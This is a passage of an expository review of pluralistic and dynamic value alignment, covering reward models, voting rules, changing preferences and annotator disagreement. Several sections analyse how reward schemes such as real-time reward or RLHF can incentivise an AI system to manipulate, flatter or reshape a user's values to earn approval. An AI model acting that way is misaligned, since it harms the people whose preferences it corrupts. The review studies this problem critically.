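The unanimity theorem and the lower bounds on distortion prove that a method can fail, which requires only one example of a population in which it does. They would hold even if no such population had ever used a chatbot. The Borda theorem covers every population that meets its conditions, but the Borda ranking does not always differ from the majority's. Only data on real preferences can show how often the two rankings differ.

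Ordinary training data cannot show how often these problems occur. Finding a majority cycle, or a case where Borda overrules a majority, requires many people's judgements of the same set of answers. Finding a loss of welfare also requires knowing how much each person cares. A dataset with one label per pair contains neither kind of information. To test a method on cyclic preferences, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from an existing dataset by switching between ratings of honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities. This shows how cycles could arise when people judge by different criteria, but not how often they do.

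The Borda theorem describes a perfect fit to unlimited data, whereas a real reward model generalises from a few labels on each of many prompts. Halpern and colleagues stress that the reward matters only through the policy trained on it, so an error in comparing two answers that the policy would never give does no harm. The proofs also assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking or set of utilities, even where they allow for randomness in people's choices.

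## Formal models of values that change

A person whose values change poses much the same problem for a developer as a divided population, because her earlier and later judgements disagree and the model has to act on some combination of them. A chatbot that she consults every week may also change what she values. If training rewards the chatbot for her later approval, it can reward it for changing her so that she approves more easily. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this situation.

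### A reward function that the AI can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each frame of mind the person might be in. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) and write it as

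$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle.$$

In this model, $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score she would give, in cognitive state $\theta$, to an action $a$ that turns state $s$ into $s'$. $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. Since $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, an action can change the standard by which the person will judge later actions.

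In practice, Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be what the best available method would learn from the person's feedback at the time. A change in $R_\theta$ may therefore come from tiredness or a false belief rather than new values. They argue that no known method can reliably separate these causes, so a developer has to handle them together.

For example, suppose an assistant talks to a woman 20 times and each time gives her either P or Q. At first she values P at 5 and Q at 4. Once she has had Q ten times, she values Q at 9 from then on and still values P at 5. In the notation above, $\Theta$ has two members, and $s$ counts how often she has had Q.

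| Policy | Score by her first values | Score by her values at each moment | Score by her values at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always Q | 80 | 130 | 180 |

The total of 130 comes from ten occasions scored at 4 and ten scored at 9. The policy "always P" is better by her first values, while "always Q" is better by both of the other standards.

Whether the change is a success or a manipulation depends on which standard one accepts, and the same scores are consistent with either judgment. Suppose the woman is the one who has quarrelled with her sister. If P is help with making peace and Q is agreement with her grievances, the assistant has taught her to enjoy resentment, and most people would side with her first values. But if P is agreement and Q is frank criticism, she has learned to value honesty, and most people would side with her later values.

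Carroll and colleagues make this point with two cases modelled with identical numbers. In one, an AI system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. Both dislike the influence beforehand and want more of it afterwards. A general rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best under every set of values the person could come to hold.

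Making $\theta$ part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The most natural such function scores each step by the values the person holds at that step, which amounts to choosing the 130 over the 80 without giving a reason. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a developer has decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward can express the decision. The developer can therefore implement any answer about whose values count, but still has to choose one.

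### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a whole course of interaction. The table below applies each to the example, assuming the woman would have P every time if the assistant did nothing.

| Definition | Values that score each step | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at that step | Always Q | Rewards changing her if later gains cover the cost |
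| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Always Q | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | Always P | Can lock in her first values, or change her in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would hold at that step without the AI | Always P | Gives up on improving her values, and can still change her for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at that step, but the AI may not affect how they develop | Always P | Often allows only inaction |
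| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, looking one step ahead | Always P | Allows tricks that pay off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to justify the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Always P | One objecting set can block a change |

Real-time reward suits anyone who wants people to be satisfied at each moment. Systems that recommend videos or posts pursue something like it when they maximise total clicks. The incentive to change people can grow with the length of the interaction. Over 12 occasions, always P scores 60 and always Q scores 58. Over 13, always Q leads by 67 to 65 because its later scores of 9 have made up for its early loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for settings with two possible cognitive states, an irreversible change between them and no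 chance events. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will change her.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points under both sets of values, yet the AI keeps up the influence until the last step because 20 per step is more than 5. This treats scores from two frames of mind as if they were on the same scale, which is as doubtful as adding up different people's welfare.

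Under final reward, objections along the way do not count. Over ten occasions, always choosing Q beats always choosing P by 90 to 50 under final reward, but loses by 50 to 40 under real-time reward.

An AI that maximises reward based on a person's initial values gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can reinforce values she would later have questioned. For example, if a developer fits a reward model to a therapy patient who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that maximises this reward will encourage those patterns. Maximising initial reward can also lead the AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there once he is miserable.

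Making the AI look only one step ahead works in the example of P and Q, because P wins every comparison at the start. It fails with clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may also only appear to have a short horizon. If it chooses each video by how long it expects the whole viewing session to last, and the company keeps retraining it on the results, then under idealised conditions it ends up planning for the whole session.

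ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can beat by some of those sets of values without doing worse by another. This permits some influence. If someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible later self agrees that staying stuck is worst, the AI may encourage either career. In the example of P and Q, however, ParetoUD rules out Q because of the woman's first values. If Q is frank criticism that she would come to appreciate, the AI would withhold it from her under five of the eight definitions. A policy also fails if it does worse than inaction by any values the AI could produce in the person, even fanatical ones, so the test can become harder to pass as the AI gains more ways of corrupting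 people.

Which of these definitions RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the annotator scores the whole answer in the frame of mind the answer has put her in. Persuading or flattering her can then earn as much reward as helping her. If each complete answer is a step, standard RLHF resembles myopic reward. Training over long simulated conversations against a reward model fitted beforehand would resemble initial reward. Carroll and colleagues say these comparisons need idealised assumptions, for instance that the conversation reveals the person's frame of mind. Without those assumptions, the fitted score blends many annotators' frames of mind and acts as a privileged reward that nobody chose.

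Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these small examples, so, as with the voting proofs, the failures may be rare in practice. The failure of eight definitions also doesn't prove that every other definition must fail. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and they point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up their model and argues that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". On that view, developers have to state which changes are acceptable, because they can't prevent all of them.

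### Whether a fixed target can ever be enough

In the essay *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly that no fixed representation of human values is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable, acts more independently and meets new situations. This would apply to a written constitution as well as a reward model.

Spizzirri's argument combines three premises. David Hume observed that facts about what people do never entail what they ought to do. A click on answer B may express a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri argues that more clicks won't resolve the ambiguity. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so any single scale must weigh them arbitrarily. Spizzirri adds an "extended frame problem", in which a widely used AI system changes the world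 in ways that alter the meaning of terms in its specification. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to obtain consent, understood as explicit approval. If users come to trust the assistant as a companion, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and under the original definition this approval is indistinguishable from free consent.

Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Richer data about choices might narrow Hume's gap, but if Berlin is right, those data record conflicts that have no stable resolution. A developer could respect Berlin's point by keeping several objectives separate, but the system still needs a way to choose between them when it acts, and by Hume's argument the data cannot determine that choice. Both remedies also fix their concepts in advance, so they go out of date as the system changes the world.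 Spizzirri says the failure occurs at "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs.

The first two premises give little reason to prefer a changing target to a fixed one. If facts never entail values, they don't do so for a system that learns continuously either, and Spizzirri admits that open specification does not close Hume's gap. Spizzirri also acknowledges that Berlin's problem returns whenever any agent has to act. An open system could, however, offer the chance to revise a bad compromise later.

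The case against fixed targets therefore rests mostly on the extended frame problem, but a target can be fixed in two senses. A list of approved answers is fixed in its contents. The rule "score each step by the values the person holds then" also stays the same, but the scores it gives change with the person's values. Carroll and colleagues prove that one fixed reward can express any way of scoring whole histories, which shows how much a rule of this second kind can accommodate. Spizzirri would answer that applying such a rule still means interpreting people through categories chosen at the start, and the example of consent partly supports this. The essay illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how quickly those categories fail in practice, which is an empirical question.

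Spizzirri also concedes that, although the argument shows that known remedies fail together, an undiscovered one might work. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. The prediction that they will fail for autonomous systems is "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", and a fixed system that stayed aligned under the conditions named above would refute it. Spizzirri also accepts that the strongest objection has merit: "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution that nobody has built. An open system could drift or be manipulated, and the arrangements for supervising it might become fixed.

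### Retraining as a reply

Developers can respond to changing values by periodically collecting new judgements and retraining the system. Spizzirri objects that this "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. That is true, but a slightly outdated target may do little harm. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the gap between the target and people's current values tolerable, and expects trouble mainly once a system can exploit that gap faster than its developers can close it. Retraining every few months could be good enough for a chatbot whose users' values shift over years.

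Someone has to decide when values have changed enough to retrain a model. One person's ratings often differ between two occasions for trivial reasons, so differences between new and old labels are weak evidence that values have changed. The developer chooses whom to ask, which questions to repeat and how large a shift justifies the expense of retraining. It also has a commercial interest in the result if the new values favour more use of its product.

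New labels also don't show why someone changed. Suppose the woman in the example has already had Q ten times when the developer asks for her preferences again. She now puts Q at 9 and P at 5, and a model trained on this will keep giving her Q. The labels would be the same whether she had thought carefully about her sister or the assistant had worn her down. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may fail to undo lock-in, since a person the AI has influenced may ask to stay as she is.

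Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person's values would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A developer could estimate this by comparing users with similar people who don't use the model, though such people become harder to find as AI spreads. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the model influenced users' values, not that the influence was harmful, since a good teacher also influences students' values.

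Philosophers have proposed tests for whether a change is legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Always Q passes this test because the woman's later values score it at 180, against 100 for always P. Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce the approving judgement, and proposed requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge. On these scores, always Q fails his test because her initial values give it only 80. However, Pettigrew lets each judgement take account of the person's values at other times, so the woman might still approve beforehand if she respected her future tastes. His stricter test protects her from flattery, but it may also block frank advice she would later be glad of.

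### Updating a jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, May 2026) proposes a three-stage pipeline for keeping up with a changing population that is cheaper than full retraining. Freedman worries that full retraining may cost so much that developers postpone it, leaving old values in place.

The developer begins by collecting comparisons labelled with the identity of each annotator, and fits a small set of shared scoring functions $V$ together with a list of weights $w_n$ for each annotator $n$. The annotator's personal reward model is then

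$$R_n = w_nV.$$

The shared functions act as common dimensions of disagreement, and the weights record where one person stands on them.

When a user asks a question, the language model drafts a varied set of answers. Each personal reward model in a jury ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, because near-identical drafts don't change its outcome. Anyone with access to the rankings can check how the rule produced the winner, whereas a pooled reward leaves no such record.

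Later, the developer asks new people some of the original questions. The developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the new people's weights, which takes far less data and computing. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights. The developer then adds the new people's reward models to the pool of possible jurors and, in one version of the scheme, removes the oldest jurors.

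Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire, such as care, authority and purity, as the shared functions, and set the weights by hand. The sixteenth-century group, for example, was 75% traditionalist and 25% reformist, while the twenty-first-century group was 70% progressive and 30% conservative. The fitted reward models' ordering matched the one implied by the simulated people's true values for between 86% and 91% of answer pairs.

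Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries most often chose the sixteenth-century favourite under instant-runoff voting and the twentieth-century favourite under the Borda count. The twenty-first-century favourite was not the most frequent choice under any rule, so adding new jurors may have little effect unless old ones retire.

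For juries that retire members after $\omega$ rounds of recruitment, Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can lie from the population's:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{estimation}+\text{sampling}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The estimation term covers mistakes in fitting the jurors' weights, and the sampling term covers the chance that the jurors are unrepresentative. The last term is the error from keeping older jurors, where $\delta$ is the most that the population's values can shift between rounds. Keeping five rounds of jurors adds at most $2\delta$. Keeping only the latest round adds nothing, but it leaves a smaller and less reliable jury. The developer has to know or guess $\delta$ to choose how many rounds to keep. The limit applies to values, not verdicts, so a small error could still change the result of a close vote.

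The simulation shows that the method can recover values that Freedman put in, and Freedman presents it only as a proof of concept. It doesn't test whether dimensions learned in one period can represent the values of another, because the same six concerns generated the data for all three centuries. The proof doesn't address this problem either, because it measures each person's values only as far as the original dimensions can represent them. If people came to care about something outside those dimensions, such as the manipulated consent in Spizzirri's example, new weights could not represent it, and repeating the original questions might not reveal it.

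Freedman warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule could give unrepresentative results an appearance of democratic legitimacy. The pipeline also tracks a population rather than an individual, so the woman's change of mind about her sister affects the jury only if she happens to be among the new recruits. Freedman's model of drift deliberately does not distinguish people who change their values from people who are replaced. It also leaves out the cause of the change. If the AI's own answers had moved public opinion, the new jurors would hold the altered opinions, and the pipeline would count this as successful tracking.

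## What goes wrong when people with different values talk

A pooled reward and a jury of reward models both score an answer by how well it suits the people who judge it. But people often ask a chatbot to write something for somebody else, who never sees the prompt and may hold different values. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, Ruth, earns twice as much as her sister, Clare, and their father's care costs £900 a month. Ruth thinks they should each pay half, or £450. Clare thinks they should pay in proportion to their incomes, with Ruth paying £600 and Clare £300. Each asks an assistant trained with RLHF to help her write to the other.

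The argument that one fixed score will serve the sisters badly has four steps. First, they mean different things by "fair". Second, the sender and recipient of a message judge it differently. Third, the exchange changes what each sister wants. Fourth, a message's value depends on how the conversation ends.

### Two meanings of "fair"

Ruth asks for a message that will get Clare to pay "her fair share". An annotator who agrees with Ruth will prefer a draft that asks for £450, while one who agrees with Clare will prefer one that asks for £300. Both can sincerely report that they chose the fairer draft. The stored label records which draft the annotator chose, but not what they meant by "fair". A questionnaire about values might not reveal the difference either, since both sisters could say that fairness matters a great deal to them.

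In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that values acquire a definite meaning only in a particular situation. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. On their account, people can differ in how they interpret a value, what they do to realise it and how they rank it against other values.

They illustrate differences of interpretation with rival philosophical accounts of fairness. A principle from John Rawls favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, while one from Aristotle requires treating like cases alike. Even people who accept the same principle may apply it differently. Under Aristotle's principle, the sisters could receive equal shares because both are daughters, or unequal shares because they earn different amounts.

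How people act on a value depends on the setting. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off might worry most about approving loans that people can't repay when designing a lending system, but about missed diagnoses when designing a medical one. People can also share a value but rank it differently. A tenant might agree that equal shares are fair and still care more about keeping up with her own rent.

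RLHF records little about why an annotator prefers one answer to another. In an invented example from Arzberger and colleagues, a crowd worker asks a model for advice on stress and prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one because she is under acute stress. The data don't include her state of mind, so training treats her choice as evidence that sympathy is better in general. One such label would hardly affect a model, but the error would matter if many annotators judged answers in a state that most users don't share.

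Arzberger and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully define a value before the situation arises. This is harder to act on because they define a situation by a nearly infinite number of factors, including mood, culture and personal history, which no dataset could fully record. They accept that situations have much in common and that developers can often group people who share values. They show that developers have to leave some factors out, but not which omissions do serious harm.

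### One label for different things

Annotators interpret "helpful" differently, a problem familiar to psychologists who design tests. They distinguish a construct, the thing they want to measure, from an indicator, the question they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the construct in the same way for everyone who answers it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, applies this idea to annotation. When a form asks which answer is more helpful, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps she can take. The question then lacks measurement invariance, and a reward model fitted to the labels averages the answers to three different questions.

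Asking annotators the same question again can distinguish people who waver from people who are firmly divided, but it can't show whether firmly divided people disagree about values or only about the meaning of a word. Suppose one annotator always picks the more informative answer and another always picks the more comforting one. If the developer repeats every question a month later, both will make the same choices as before, whether they have different values or just interpret a word in the question differently.

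Researchers need other evidence to tell whether annotators understand a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or comparing how each group's answers to several related questions relate to one another. They also recommend analysing differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they match on the underlying construct. A simpler check would be to ask annotators which answer is more informative and which is more comforting. If two annotators agree on both points but disagree about which answer is more helpful, they are probably using the word "helpful" differently.

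The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues say that personalised models may be appropriate if people hold different values, but that the developer should improve the question if people interpret it differently.

The sisters' disagreement over the word "fair" is partly about its meaning and partly about their values. A developer could remove the ambiguity from the data by replacing "fair" with two criteria, "asks for equal shares" and "asks for shares according to means". The sisters would then agree about which draft meets which criterion, but they would still disagree about what Clare should pay.

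### How differently people read the same argument

Several groups of researchers have measured how often people see different values in the same text. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) describe an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in "many new and fresh ideas". One annotator linked the argument to universalism, since such a system could give everybody equal opportunities. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, since the system might solve problems more effectively.

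Using four annotators' labels for eight values, Homayounirad and colleagues trained language models to predict which arguments the annotators would disagree about. The best model achieved an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.) An argument's text therefore helps predict whether annotators will disagree about it, which would be surprising if all disagreement came from random carelessness. But some arguments may be harder to label, and Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that differences in perspective can be confounded with noise.

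In a much larger study, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values. Although the participants had first completed a training exercise and a comprehension test, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that they put the values in the same order. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because most posts express few of the values and a small change in one rating can reorder many of them.

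For eight of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Individuals differed most from the group on three values, including caring and dependability, the two most at issue between Ruth and Clare. The average gap was about 1.6 points for caring and 1.5 for dependability on a scale from 0 to 6, but only 0.4 for personal security. Part of this contrast may arise because people more often agree that a rarely expressed value is absent.

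A model can learn some of these differences. When Epstein and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, its predictions correlated with that person's ratings at 0.33, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the consensus. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a very small study, in which five annotators labelled 50 comments by Dutch citizens on energy policy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.51 for a comment's topic but 0.01 for its values. Showing a language model how an annotator had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten comments raised its average F1 score for predicting that annotator's value labels from 0.22 to 0.35.

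These researchers asked which values a text expresses, not which of two answers is better. On preferences, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of two datasets used to train reward models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest could include ambiguous questions and differences in taste as well as moral disagreement.

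### Whether different values predict disagreement

If conflicting values often cause quarrels, people whose values differ more should disagree more often. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) tested this on Reddit in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* They used a language model to estimate the values of about 19,000 users from 11.4 million comments, then compared pairs of users who had disagreed to pairs who had agreed.

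Most of the 100 tests by van der Meer and colleagues favoured the hypothesis of no difference. Six gave at least moderate evidence that disagreeing pairs had less similar values, and five of those came from discussions of Black Lives Matter, where users' values varied most. With so many tests, a few positive results could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced one estimated profile in each pair with a participant's own answers to a values questionnaire, most results were inconclusive, but this part had only 26 participants.

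These results count against the simple claim that people quarrel because they have different values. They do less damage to the argument about the sisters, which only requires that people disagree about the question at hand. The sisters' general values may be identical, and a profile that records how often someone mentions security or benevolence can't show whether she thinks a fair share is £450 or £300. When van der Meer and colleagues read some of the exchanges that didn't fit their hypothesis, they found users who disagreed about whether a decision was good without explaining what they meant by "good".

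### A message has a sender and a recipient

Suppose the assistant can write either of two messages from Ruth to Clare. In Draft 1, Ruth says that Clare is behaving badly and demands £450 a month. In Draft 2, Ruth sets out the costs, says she can't go on paying alone and asks what Clare can manage. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| Draft | Ruth's rating (sender) | Clare's rating (recipient) | Average | Worse-off rating |
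|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Draft 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

Draft 1 wins if only the sender's rating counts. Draft 2 wins if the developer uses the average of the two ratings or the lower of the two. With a weighted average, draft 2 wins whenever Clare's rating has more than a third of the weight. Using the average and using the lower rating can also lead to different choices. If Ruth rated a third draft 10 and Clare rated it 4, that draft would have the highest average, at 7, but draft 2 would still win if the developer used the lower rating.

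Collecting more labels from people in Ruth's position wouldn't capture Clare's view. Annotators usually judge whether an answer helps the person who asked for it, so even if they all agreed on draft 1, the recipient's rating would be missing. This can happen even if the sisters share the same values. If Clare were writing, she might give her own draft 1 a 9, and Ruth might give it a 2. Assuming homogeneity therefore means assuming both that people share the same values and that it doesn't matter whether they send or receive the message.

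One argument for counting only the sender is that Ruth is the one using the assistant, so it should represent her as a lawyer represents a client. Clare can ask her own assistant for help. But suppose each sister sends one message and receives one, and her total is the sum of her ratings of the two.

| | Clare sends draft 1 | Clare sends draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth sends draft 1** | Ruth 11, Clare 11 | Ruth 15, Clare 9 |
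| **Ruth sends draft 2** | Ruth 9, Clare 15 | Ruth 13, Clare 13 |

Ruth gains 2 points by sending draft 1, whatever Clare sends, and the same is true for Clare. But if both send draft 1, each ends up with 11 points instead of the 13 she would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. Assistants that serve only the sender would lead both sisters to send draft 1. Both would be better off, by their own ratings, if their assistants also gave weight to the recipient.

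Counting the recipient's ratings can go wrong too. If Clare gave a 1 to every message that asked her for money, the worse-off rule would favour a message that asked for nothing. It would also let a bully veto a firm message from his victim. Someone has to decide how much weight the recipient gets, and a developer might reasonably give her more in a letter between sisters than in a complaint to a landlord.

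Personalisation doesn't solve the problem either. Arzberger and colleagues warn that adapting a model to each user could leave people hearing only what they already believe. If each sister's assistant adapted fully to her taste as a sender, both would produce draft 1. Arzberger and colleagues discuss the alternative of seeking an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people can accept for different reasons. The sisters might agree that their father's bills come first, but they might not agree on anything that determines how much Clare pays. Arzberger and colleagues accept that attempts at consensus can end in stalemate or favour the more powerful party.

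### The exchange changes what each sister wants

Ruth gives draft 1 a 9 before she hears from Clare. If she sends draft 2 instead, and Clare replies that she has been driving their father to hospital twice a week, Ruth may now give draft 1 only a 3. She may also find that she wants Clare to acknowledge her efforts more than she wants the £450.

If Ruth had sent draft 1, Clare might not have mentioned the hospital, and Ruth might still give that draft a 9. So the draft the assistant recommends can affect the standard Ruth later uses to judge it, as in the formal models of changing values. Here, though, the influence passes through another person, Clare, whose wishes are also changing.

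*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides some evidence on how values shift in conversation. It examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to label the values that the poster and the challenger expressed, then measured how far these differed.

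The difference in values over the whole conversation significantly predicted whether the challenger would succeed, and an increase of one standard deviation went with roughly 32% lower odds of a delta. The difference in the first exchange was not a significant predictor. Challengers whose usual values, as expressed in other discussions, were closer to the poster's were also slightly more successful.

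Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as a sign that successful challengers increasingly appeal to values the other person has expressed. The study is observational, so the causation could also run the other way, since a poster who has just changed her mind may start to echo the person who persuaded her. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave both people more chances to express shared values, and the researchers chose not to adjust for length. People may also express values they don't hold. Still, the results suggest that it is hard to predict from an opening message how the discussion will end.

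### How the conversation ends

An annotator usually rates a draft before anyone has replied to it. Suppose Ruth cares only about the outcome, and values a settlement at 10 and a permanent break at 0. If draft 1 leads to a settlement 30% of the time and draft 2 does so 60% of the time, their expected values are 3 and 6, so draft 2 is better even by Ruth's standards alone. But if Clare ignores polite requests and responds only to blunt ones, the percentages could be reversed, which would make draft 1 better without any change in wording.

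Preference data may also be biased towards the blunter draft. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite evidence that people comparing answers in pairs tend to favour assertive ones. An annotator who never sees Clare's reply has little to correct this bias.

A developer could instead train the assistant on whole conversations and reward good endings. This would avoid judging too early, but after ten messages it would be hard to tell which one had caused a break. The developer would also need someone to score the ending. If Clare agrees to pay £450 and stops visiting, Ruth may call it a success for the first month and a disaster after a year, while Clare may call it a defeat from the start.

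### What a reward model can learn from the prompt

The best objection to this argument is that a reward model takes the whole prompt as input, so it can score draft 2 higher if Ruth writes that she wants to stay on good terms with Clare.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, develop this idea mathematically. They assume that a prompt $x$ leaves several contexts $z$ possible, such as different things the user might want. Let $\Delta_z$ be how much better draft 1 is than draft 2 in context $z$, and let $\Delta$ be the average of $\Delta_z$ over the contexts, weighted by their probabilities $p(z\mid x)$. With hats for the model's estimates, they show that

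$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\;\le\;\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z|\;+\;\sum_z|\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)|.$$

The first sum measures mistakes in judging the drafts once the context is known. The second measures mistakes in guessing the context.

Suppose, in another invented case, that draft 1 is 4 points better than draft 2 if Ruth wants to express her anger and 4 points worse if she wants the bills paid. If 30% of people who write her prompt want to express anger, then $\Delta=0.3\times4-0.7\times4=-1.6$, and draft 2 is better on average. A model that scores the drafts correctly in both contexts but estimates the proportion at 70% will get $\hat\Delta=+1.6$ and choose draft 1. Ruth could correct this error by adding a sentence about what she wants.

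Experiments partly support the objection. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends entirely on the stated context. Existing models improved when given the context but didn't always make full use of it. After further training on such examples, a fairly small model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and a much larger Llama model on the datasets tested, so this weakness looks correctable. However, a language model generated the examples, and the researchers deliberately made the right answer easy to identify from the context, which is harder to do in real family quarrels.

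Context also reduces disagreement between people. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), adding questions and answers about what the user wanted raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points, and sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher. Some apparent conflicts of values therefore come from missing information. In an appendix to *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model also judged answers more accurately when the prompt described the user's preferences.

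But two problems remain. One is that Ruth's prompt contains only what she knows and chooses to mention. If she doesn't know about the hospital visits, the prompt won't mention them. The model can ask Ruth questions or write a message asking Clare, but it can't recover Clare's side from Ruth's account.

The other problem would persist even if the prompt contained everything. Suppose the model knows that the ratings are 9 and 2 for draft 1, and 7 and 6 for draft 2. It still needs a rule for combining them:

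$$r(x,y)=F\big(u_{\text{sender}}(x,y),\,u_{\text{recipient}}(x,y)\big).$$

A fuller prompt improves the estimates of the two ratings $u$, but it doesn't determine the rule $F$. The rule might vary with the prompt, giving the recipient more weight in family letters than in legal complaints, but that variation would have to come from the annotators' labels or a developer's instructions. The mathematics of Pitis and colleagues doesn't address this question, because it defines an answer's value by the prompt writer's intent and has no separate term for the recipient.

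### Misunderstanding Clare and discounting her

Two different faults can lead an assistant to give Ruth draft 1. It may fail to understand that Clare will take the message as an insult, or it may predict her reaction correctly but have a reward that favours Ruth's reading.

A developer could tell them apart by asking the model to predict Clare's rating of each draft. If it predicts an 8 for draft 1, it is wrong about her preferences, and more information or better training on context should help. If it predicts a 2 and still recommends draft 1 when Ruth asks for help, the fault probably lies in what training rewarded. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that predicts the rating correctly when asked directly may not use the same information when writing.

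Without such a test, a failure to respond to context is hard to interpret. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried to steer openly available reward models towards the opinions of particular social groups by changing the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases. The models may have lacked information about what members of those groups think, or training may have led them to score other opinions more highly whatever the prompt said. A group label is also weaker evidence of someone's preferences than a description of what they want. Dobrinoiu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had little success predicting individuals' judgements from their demographic details.

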